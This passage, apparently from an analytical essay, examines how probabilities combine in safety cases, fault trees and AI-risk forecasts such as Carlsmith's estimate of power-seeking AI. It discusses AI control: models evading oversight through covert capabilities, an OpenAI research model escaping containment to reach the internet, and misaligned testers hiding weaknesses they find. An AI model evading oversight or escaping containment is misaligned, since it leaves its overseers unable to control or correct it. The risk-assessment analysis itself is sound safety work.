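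On its own, the zero on easy tasks would have raised confidence from 80% to 92.1%. It lowers confidence here because it casts doubt on the equipment that produced the better evidence. An analyst who treated the two tests as independent legs would have multiplied the doubts and become more confident.

### Twelve methods and a counterexample

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tested whether more elaborate methods do better. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, they examined twelve proposed ways to quantify confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and two used other methods. Dempster–Shafer theory lets an analyst leave part of her belief unassigned when she has no evidence either way. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to the inventors' own examples and found that every method could produce implausible results.

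The same kind of test exposes a problem in Guiochet and colleagues' formula for claims that depend on all their sub-claims. Each sub-claim gets a weight between 0 and 1 for its importance. If the analyst is fully confident in every sub-claim, the confidence in the whole is the average of the weights. If she has no confidence in one of them, she multiplies that average by one minus that sub-claim's weight.

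Suppose a system is safe if the developer has dealt with two hazards, a severe one with a weight of 1 and a minor one with a weight of 0.1.

| What the safety case covers | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The severe hazard only, fully dealt with | 1 | 100% |
| Both hazards, both fully dealt with | (1 + 0.1) / 2 | 55% |
| Both hazards, with no confidence about the minor one | 0.55 × (1 − 0.1) | 49.5% |

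Mentioning a minor hazard that the developer has certainly dealt with cuts the confidence from 100% to 55%. Under the product rule, it would stay at 100%, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The confidence falls because a low weight is supposed to mean that a hazard matters little, but Guiochet and colleagues also take it to mean that the step from the sub-claims to the conclusion is doubtful. A developer could therefore get a higher score by leaving minor hazards out.

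Bloomfield and Rushby think their own method escapes the criticism because it checks soundness separately and then needs only a simple calculation. They are partly right, since a reviewer who looks for missing hazards before anyone calculates should notice the omission. But the separate check doesn't deal with dependence between the sub-claims, or with inputs that nobody can estimate well.

A single probability of 50% can reflect either evenly balanced evidence or a lack of evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes a method that separates the two by carrying belief, disbelief and uncertainty up the argument as three figures that add up to 1. An assumption might have a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.1. The distinction is easy to lose. One of the paper's test cases is labelled "full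 uncertainty", but its disbelief is 1 and its uncertainty is 0, which means the analyst is sure the assumption is false.

Another option is to count resolved doubts instead of estimating probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to report how many of the identified doubts a team has resolved, such as nine out of ten. The count isn't a probability, and nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. Its bias is the opposite of the product rule's, because listing more doubts can improve the result. A team that has resolved one of two serious doubts can move from one out of two to nine out of ten by adding and resolving eight trivial ones.

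### Which leg supports the conclusion that current AI is low-risk?

AI developers' risk assessments mostly use words rather than probabilities, but they combine claims in the same ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, is low. For each of three kinds of misalignment, it assesses how serious the problem is and how likely Anthropic is to prevent a catastrophe from it.

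| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across most situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in certain situations | Low expected harm | Likely |

Any of the three kinds could cause a catastrophe, so the rows meet at an OR joint and their risks add up. Within the middle row, a catastrophe requires both that the misalignment exists and that the safeguards fail. Suppose the "very unlikely" misalignment has a 2% chance of existing, and the safeguards, which are "somewhat likely" to contain it, have a 60% chance of doing so. If the two are independent, the chance of uncontained misalignment is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If misalignment that escapes the tests also escapes the safeguards, the chance is 2%. Most of the reassurance in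 this row therefore comes from the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

Anthropic bases that claim on four lines of evidence. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each lead it to consider severe misalignment of this kind unlikely. Experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave, and the way it trained the current models, each lead it to consider such misalignment somewhat unlikely. Its combined judgment, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four individual judgments. Combining them this way is reasonable only if the lines of evidence have largely separate weaknesses.

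The legs based on earlier models and on current tests share at least one assumption. Clean results from either are reassuring only if a misaligned model couldn't hide its misbehaviour. Anthropic defends this assumption with a separate claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to evade oversight deliberately. If there is a 5% chance that this claim is wrong, there is at least a 5% chance that both legs are uninformative, however many tests Anthropic runs. The other two legs would then have to support the conclusion by themselves. The limitations Anthropic lists for its argument include the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes and that models change suddenly as they grow.

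METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked well. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR changed none of its conclusions.

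The inability leg has been important for some time. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of the models' limited capabilities.

A safety case can reasonably rely mainly on one strong leg. A model that can't carry out a plan is safe whatever its goals, so nobody has to work out what they are. The strongest leg also sets a minimum for the combined confidence, however much the legs depend on each other. But the argument that a model can't carry out a plan stops holding as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already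 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### When greater capability weakens several legs

Greater capability may weaken the other legs as well as removing the inability leg, because a more capable model may also be better at recognising tests and evading oversight. In Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques, extreme capability or a sudden jump in it might cause four of the five techniques in the table to fail. The following invented figures show the effect on a safety case with three legs.

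| Leg | Chance of failing now | Chance after a large rise in capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't cause the harm | 2% | 60% |
| The model doesn't want to | 20% | 40% |
| Monitoring and containment would stop it | 30% | 60% |
| All three fail, if independent at each level | 0.12% | 14.4% |

The chance that all three legs fail rises 120-fold. An analyst who updated only the inability leg would get 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3.6%, and would understate the new risk by a factor of four.

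Uncertainty about the model's current capability has a similar effect. If there is a 10% chance that the model has already reached the higher level, the chance that all three legs fail is 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 14.4%, or about 1.5%. Averaging each leg's chance of failure separately and then multiplying gives 7.8% × 22% × 33%, or about 0.6%. Capability affects all three legs at once, as freezing weather affects the pumps, so the analyst should estimate the chance that all three fail at each level of capability and then average the results.

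She may have little evidence for the figures at the higher level. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. If it has, more results of the same kind wouldn't strengthen the leg. Cotra also objects that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly check, so an evaluator often can't tell which leg a conclusion relies on.

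OpenAI says safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. Its early guidelines, from September 2026, cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. In November, OpenAI introduced safety cases into its process and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The main protections are containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

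The failure probabilities of the layers within a stage can be multiplied if the layers fail independently, but the risks of the stages add up, because a catastrophe can happen at any stage. If each of the three stages has a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 3%. Excellent safeguards at release therefore can't make up for poor containment during research. Containment has already failed once, when an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026.

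At each stage's review, the developer can re-estimate every leg for its current model instead of reusing figures from a weaker one. Some legs may also get stronger as models become more capable. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the containment, so the testers should improve along with the models they help to contain. These tests are least useful when the contained model can find a weakness that the testers can't, or when a misaligned tester finds a weakness and doesn't report it.

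## Does the layout of a tree change the estimate?

Equivalent fault trees have the same minimal cut sets, so a computer calculates the same answer from any of them. But the layout may change the probabilities people supply, because their estimates depend on which causes the tree lists, how finely it divides them, and whether people judge the whole directly or only its parts.

### A car that won't start

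*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) tested this with a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Two other groups saw the tree with three named branches removed, so those causes belonged under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results. The last row of the table shows what "all other problems" should have received, based on the estimates made with the full tree.

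| Share of starting failures | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29 people) | Second pruned tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
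| All other problems, if nobody forgot the missing branches | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the first pruned tree should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" sixfold, but they didn't even double it. They gave most of the pruned branches' share to the branches they could see.

Car mechanics with about 15 years' experience did the same. Those who saw the first pruned tree gave "all other problems" 21.5%, but the estimates of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students moved only 16%. But the two groups of mechanics had only 29 people in total, and they still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

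In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An omitted cause can therefore lower a risk estimate twice, first because the analyst doesn't count it and then because reviewers don't notice it is missing.

Splitting a branch had the opposite effect. People thought a set of problems caused about 30% more failures when it was shown as two branches instead of one, for instance when the ignition system was divided. A designer could make the ignition system look like a better place to spend money than the fuel system by drawing it as two branches. Adding detail under a branch made little difference. People could judge from a branch's name how troublesome it would look with all its causes listed.

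Asking about successes instead of failures can also change people's estimates, although an engineer can convert a fault tree into a success tree without changing the result. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated how deadly various illnesses are. Those asked how many of every 100,000 flu sufferers die gave an average of 393. Those asked how many survive for each one who dies gave answers equivalent to 26 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 1 death per 100,000.

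### Why "all other problems" gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that the credibility of a fault tree's cover story accounted for none of the underestimate. They varied that credibility to test whether the students' low estimates for the last branch might have been sensible, since someone who trusts a tree's author may assume that it includes every important cause.

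The main reason was availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Listing battery faults in the tree brings them to mind, whereas "all other problems" doesn't suggest any particular fault.

Ambiguity about which branch a fault belongs to also contributed. A corroded cable could count as a battery fault or a starting-system fault, so someone who sees only a battery branch may reasonably put it there. Some of the share that moved to the visible branches may therefore reflect people sorting faults differently rather than forgetting them.

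### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for results like these. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If H is the description someone is judging and A is the alternative, then:

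judged P(H) = support for H / (support for H + support for A)

"Unpacking" a description means replacing it with a list of its parts. This usually increases its support, because the list brings possibilities to mind or makes them stand out more. In the car study, people gave one set of causes 14.0% when it was grouped under "all other problems" and 46.8% when three of the causes had their own branches.

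Suppose the support for "the safeguard fails" is 1 and the support for "the safeguard works" is 4. The judged chance of failure is 1/5, or 20%. The layout can then change it in either direction:

- If the analyst lists three ways to fail, and this raises the support for failure to 1.5, the judged chance becomes 1.5/5.5, or 27%.
- If she instead lists the ways in which staff could rescue the situation, and this raises the support for success to 6, the judged chance becomes 1/7, or 14%.
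- If she does both, the judged chance is 1.5/7.5, which is 20% again.

A fault tree details only the ways a system can fail. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about nuclear waste by explaining how improbable each kind of leak is. His listeners may leave thinking they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong.

Support theory also predicts a problem for the sum rule. Suppose exactly one of three suspects committed a crime, and the evidence against each is equally strong. Someone judging the first suspect might give him a support of 1 and give "one of the others" 1.5 instead of 2, because that description packs two suspects together. Her probability for the first suspect is then 1/2.5, or 40%. If she judges the other two in the same way, her probabilities add up to 120%. An analyst who asks about possible causes of an accident one at a time and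 adds the answers can overstate the risk in the same way, even if no two causes can occur together. Tversky and Koehler found that the excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies, such as the number of cases in 100, instead of probabilities.

Later experiments showed that unpacking can also lower an estimate. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues varied which examples they listed. Typical examples had no effect, but untypical ones reduced the judged probability. They proposed that people already think of typical cases when they hear a general description, so naming those adds nothing, while untypical examples can draw attention away from them. "The car won't start because of a gnawed cable, a blocked exhaust or anything else" may sound less likely than "the car won't start", although both describe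 the same event.

Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, also found conditions in which people's probabilities for a complete set of possibilities add up to less than 100%. A hazard list that begins with exotic accidents could therefore make the total risk look smaller than a plain heading would.

### Judging the whole and multiplying the parts

People also make mistakes when they know the exact probability of every part. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a combination of several. They overestimated the chance that all of several events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

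Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe three such bets with marbles, where the player puts each marble back before drawing again:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, the reverse of the right order. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring: people start from the probability of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it far enough. They infer that planners will be too optimistic about projects in which every step has to succeed, and that people will underestimate the risk from a complex system, such as a reactor, that any one of many faults can disable.

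Even the order of the numbers can change an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

Some errors at OR joints are more basic. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two events alone, though it can't be. People's answers looked like averages of the two chances. If A has a 60% chance and B has a 10% chance, the average is 35%, but the chance of "A or B" is at least 60%.

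More experience with the parts doesn't stop people from overestimating the probability at an AND gate. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) found that experience helped people tell more likely combinations from less likely ones but didn't reduce the overestimation.

People in these experiments judged the whole directly, so the results need not conflict with the common complaint that forecasts that multiply many steps, including some forecasts of AI risk, come out too low. Those forecasts are calculated from estimates of the parts, which have errors of their own.

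Burns and Pearl measured such errors in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* (1980). They asked 107 undergraduates about their habits, beliefs and families, then paid 58 graduate students to estimate the proportions who had given particular answers. The estimates were slightly too close to 50%. In 65% of cases the true proportion was more extreme than the average estimate.

Random error could produce this pattern. Suppose someone estimates a proportion by recalling examples, but puts one in eight in the wrong category. If the true proportion is 90%, she will count 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8, or 80%. If it is 10%, she will count 20%. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) considers a similar explanation for why language models give inconsistent probabilities, with errors that resemble people's.

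The table shows both kinds of error for three independent parts that each have a 10% chance of failing. The third column assumes she estimates each part's chance of failing at 20%.

| Event | Correct | Calculated from her estimates | Judged directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0.1% | 0.8% | Too high, pulled up towards 10% |
| At least one fails | 27.1% | 48.8% | Too low, pulled down towards 10% |
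| All three work | 72.9% | 51.2% | Too high, pulled up towards 90% |

The last row shows how both findings can be true. When every step is likely, people overestimate the whole if they judge it directly and underestimate it if they multiply cautious guesses about the steps. The gap between the two estimates grows with the number of steps. For the seven red marbles, multiplying seven guesses of 80% gives 21% instead of the correct 48%, while most people bet as though the chance were above 50%.

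But multiplying cautious guesses gives too low an answer only if the steps really are likely. When each step is improbable, as in the first row, the product is too high. It may still be too low if the steps depend on each other. If the three parts are the pumps that share the weather, the chance that all three fail is 1.7%, which is higher than the product of 0.8%.

Direct judgments are also harder to fault outside the laboratory, because the steps of a real project often succeed or fail together, while the marble draws are independent by design. A planner whose direct estimate is higher than the product of the steps' probabilities may be anchoring on a single step, or she may be allowing for this dependence.

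### Does splitting a question make the answer more accurate?

Forecasters long thought decomposition was useful and carried almost no risk. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected it to help only with very large numbers that people find hard to picture. They had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. The table gives the typical error ratio for each method, where a ratio of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the true value.

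| Quantity | Estimated directly | Calculated from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
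| Men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat harvest | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but only one of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a typical gain of three- or fourfold.

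Decomposition works best when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors don't go in the same direction. If two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Neither condition held for the question about Argentine immigrants. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and their errors on the parts were not independent.

Unlike quantities, probabilities can't exceed 1, but MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that very small ones could also count as extreme values, such as the chance of dying from botulism next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. If so, the case for decomposition is strongest for rare accidents where there are good records of how often the components fail, as with a reactor's pumps and valves. It is weaker when the answer could plausibly be 20% or 60% and the parts of the estimate are just as uncertain.

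Burns and Pearl's results fit this. They used Bayes' theorem to calculate proportions from the graduate students' other estimates, and compared these with the direct estimates 48 times. The difference was significant in nine cases. The calculated figure was better in five of these and the direct estimate in four. Burns and Pearl concluded that "dogmatic decompositions" can make a judgment worse if they replace a simple question with several awkward ones.

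An analyst can estimate the answer both directly and by multiplying the parts, then investigate any large gap. MacGregor and Armstrong report that people who had two conflicting estimates tended to settle somewhere between them. For the seven marbles, averaging a direct guess of 70% with a product of 21% gives about 46%, close to the true 48%. The average is close only because the two errors are opposite and nearly equal. For three unlikely, independent failures, both methods tend to give too high an answer, so averaging can't correct the error.

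### Forecasts by language models

Developers now build decomposition into automated forecasters. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes one to five subquestions. Other forecasters answer these without knowing the main question, and the first model then uses their answers to forecast it. Hiding the main question may keep it from influencing the answers. But a forecaster who doesn't know how the subquestions fit together gives P(B) rather than P(B given A), unless the subquestion states the condition.

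*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) uses arithmetic for the last step. The system converts a starting probability to odds and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence, so a reviewer can see how much each piece contributed. If the starting probability is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and three news reports each double the odds, the result is 8 to 4, or 67%. The method assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. If two of the reports repeat the same leak, the second adds no information, and the correct figure is 50%.

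A model asked for independent parts may not find any. A prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) asks for "independent (or semi-independent)" components and gives the example of a company that might go bankrupt. The components in the example include the company's revenue and the state of the broader market, but a weak market usually reduces revenue.

Verbal ratings introduce another inconsistency. If "unlikely" means 20%, "likely" should mean 80%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models interpret most such words much as people do, but that the values they give to opposites don't always add up to 100%. A developer who asks models to rate the claims in a safety case could therefore get a different level of confidence by asking how likely each claim is instead of how unlikely.

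## Does multiplying steps understate the risk from AI?

The best-known numerical estimate of existential risk from AI is a product of six probabilities. Several critics think multiplying made it too low. Others reply that the argument does have several steps, and that listing conditions for survival instead can make the estimate too high.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He focused on systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them.

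The table compares Carlsmith's figures with three other sets. Soares gave his in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), and the forecaster Eli Lifland gave his in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The last column has the median answers of a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Carlsmith reported these in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

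| Premise, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 90% | 58% |
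| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product** | 5% | 30% | 69% | 0.2% |
| **Overall estimate** | 5% | 30% | over 77% | 1% |

Carlsmith's figures are explicitly conditional on the earlier premises. His 40% for the third premise, for example, applies to a world where people can build these systems and have strong incentives to do so. As he adds premises, the product falls from 65% to 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%. This calculation is valid by the chain rule, so the dispute is about the six inputs and about catastrophes that don't fit the premises. He would add a percentage point or two for those catastrophes.

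He also warned that the total was unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the premises, but he had told Soares that he might raise the fifth one. He had come to suspect that in scenarios where AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it often also takes over completely. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would by itself double the original estimate to about 10%.

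Both estimates are now several years old. Someone who now considers the first two premises settled, and keeps Carlsmith's 2021 figures for the other four, would get 9.9%. This is not an updated forecast, because whatever settled those premises may also be evidence about the others. The second premise, which Carlsmith put at 80%, requires strong incentives to build systems with all three of the properties he listed. Critics have since mocked that figure as if it were the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents, which is a broader claim.

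### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, had warned against this kind of calculation in 2016. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. The product is 1.6%, and Silver put the overall chance at 2%.

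When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put that chance at 74%.

Yudkowsky called the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and described three errors behind it:

- People multiply unconditional probabilities. Even those who know they should use conditional ones rarely adjust them enough, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than seeing it happen.
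- People treat every stage as necessary when the event could happen in another way.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely. Someone who wants to doubt the event will be tempted to lengthen the list.

He thought Silver had probably made the first error. That error can be large. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was an exceptional candidate who would pass each stage with a probability of 95%, and a 90% chance that he was an ordinary one who would pass each with a probability of 45%. His chance of passing any one stage, considered alone, is then 50%. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%, but his actual chance of passing all six is 8.1%, about five times as high. If he passes the first four, he is probably exceptional, and his chance of passing the last two is 68% rather than the 25% that multiplying would give.

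The mistake in the 2% forecast was to estimate the later stages without considering what success in the earlier ones would teach us. A low starting probability might still have been sensible, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and the fact that an unlikely event happened doesn't by itself make the forecast unreasonable.

Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith's 5% estimate, worrying that it came largely from how the argument was divided into steps. A forecaster who gives every step 50% will get about 1.6% from six steps and 12.5% from three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. This is weak evidence for Soares's worry, because Carlsmith used six steps and his average premise was above 50%.

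Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by writing a three-step version. He gave its steps 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is close to his original answer, but he chose the numbers to make the two versions consistent, so neither is an independent check on the other. Soares made quick guesses of his own for both versions and got 77% from three steps and 69% from six. He took the drop as a sign that even he hadn't fully corrected for the fallacy.

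### Do products match direct estimates?

If multiplying steps makes estimates too low, people's overall estimates should often be higher than the product of the probabilities they give to each premise. Carlsmith collected twelve reviews of his report. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Nine reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises, and for eight of them the overall estimate is almost exactly the product.

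The most likely explanation is that most reviewers multiplied the probabilities of their premises and reported the result, so the match probably doesn't show that the two methods agree. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose probabilities multiply to 44% but who put the overall risk at 65%. He had also raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern.

Twenty-one of the superforecasters answered separately in September 2022, and more than half gave an overall estimate close to the product of their estimates for the steps. Two gave overall estimates far above their products. One had a product of 0.4% and an overall estimate of 15%. The other had a product of 0.007% and an overall estimate of 5%, about 700 times as high.

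The second forecaster gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises. These figures make sense as the chances that a trillion-dollar disaster, a takeover and an existential catastrophe happen at all, but as conditional probabilities they would be hard to reconcile with an overall estimate of 5%. The forecaster may therefore have made Yudkowsky's first error, even though the questions stated the conditions.

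The group's median answers are harder to interpret, because only the later ones suggest that multiplying gives answers that are too low. In the first round, the medians for the steps multiplied to about 0.9%, above the median overall estimate of 0.3%. In May 2023, after the forecasters had discussed the questions and others had joined them, the medians multiplied to 0.2%, below the median overall estimate of 1%.

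Such gaps can appear even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One gives them 90% and 20%, another 20% and 90%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and these medians multiply to 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, which have a median of 18%.

The group also answered a question with fewer steps. They put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as broadly capable as people, at 40% by 2070. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for Carlsmith's question, though it covers catastrophes up to 2200 rather than 2070.

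The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about the later premises. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, and his figures multiply to 21%. For the last three, the products are 0.5% and 25%. Part of this disagreement is about values rather than events, since the last premise is that a future without human power would be a catastrophe. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that premise, their overall product would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%, still a tenth of his.

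Carlsmith updated only somewhat towards their view, because their written arguments hadn't moved him much. A larger contest had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion didn't change either side's views much. One participant complained that there was hardly any arguing in his part of the contest. The results appeared in a journal in 2025, but the forecasts are more than three years old.

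### The case for multiplying

Yudkowsky's harshest example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, which means freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because one was far more likely than the others. He also wanted to see how well the method had worked in other cases before anyone called it a fallacy.

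A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought Kaufman might still have made the first error. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone would develop the technology for revival. A forecaster with dozens of steps has to consider such explanations for each one.

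Another commenter, who had taken part in a series of forecasting contests called the Good Judgment Project, recalled that the top forecasters multiplied stages "all the time". This is useful testimony, but the commenter didn't compare those forecasters' products with direct estimates. Contest questions also usually have answers within months or years, so forecasters whose products are too low can find out and adjust, which nobody can do with estimates of human extinction.

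Other commenters objected to the name. It can refer to the three errors or to any estimate with several stages, so a critic can dismiss a forecast as a "multiple-stage fallacy" without showing what is wrong with it.

Carlsmith argued that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that someone who forecasts the result directly may overlook how many conditions it needs. In his reply to Soares, he imagined a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. A forecaster should multiply in this case and get a tiny probability. Soares agreed that some arguments are of this kind.

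Carlsmith's remedy for hidden dependence is to make the shared cause a premise. If Trump's chances at every stage depend on whether he is a good campaigner, the forecaster should first estimate the probability that he is, then estimate his chances if he is and if he isn't, as in the model of the exceptional and ordinary candidate.

The shared cause is less clear for AI. Carlsmith suggested very rapid progress or general incompetence in society's response, but he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and when powerful AI arrives. Two facts with separate causes can still be linked in a forecaster's mind. If Yudkowsky turned out to be right about several early premises, the forecaster would have reason to trust him more about the later ones. This is a form of state-of-knowledge dependence, as with two valves that share an unknown failure rate.

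Carlsmith also doubted that other routes to catastrophe changed the answer much. His six premises exclude cases where someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, or where alignment is easy but people fail at it anyway. He didn't think such cases made up more than half the risk. The effect seems moderate in Lifland's estimates too. He put the risk at 30% with all six premises and at 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

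### Conditions for survival

Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of safety, with a 95% chance that at least one premise fails. Soares objected that this version keeps the same structure, because safety still needs only one thing to go right. He wanted forecasters to compare this version with a list of things that must all go right for safety.

Soares's illustration had three conditions for humanity to survive to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and is competent. He suggested, without endorsing the figures, that someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

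Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold. If the chance of survival is 100% when they all hold and 30% otherwise, the total is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, which is about twice the original 22.5%. Yudkowsky's second error can therefore make a forecast too pessimistic if the stages are conditions for survival and the forecaster ignores other ways to survive.

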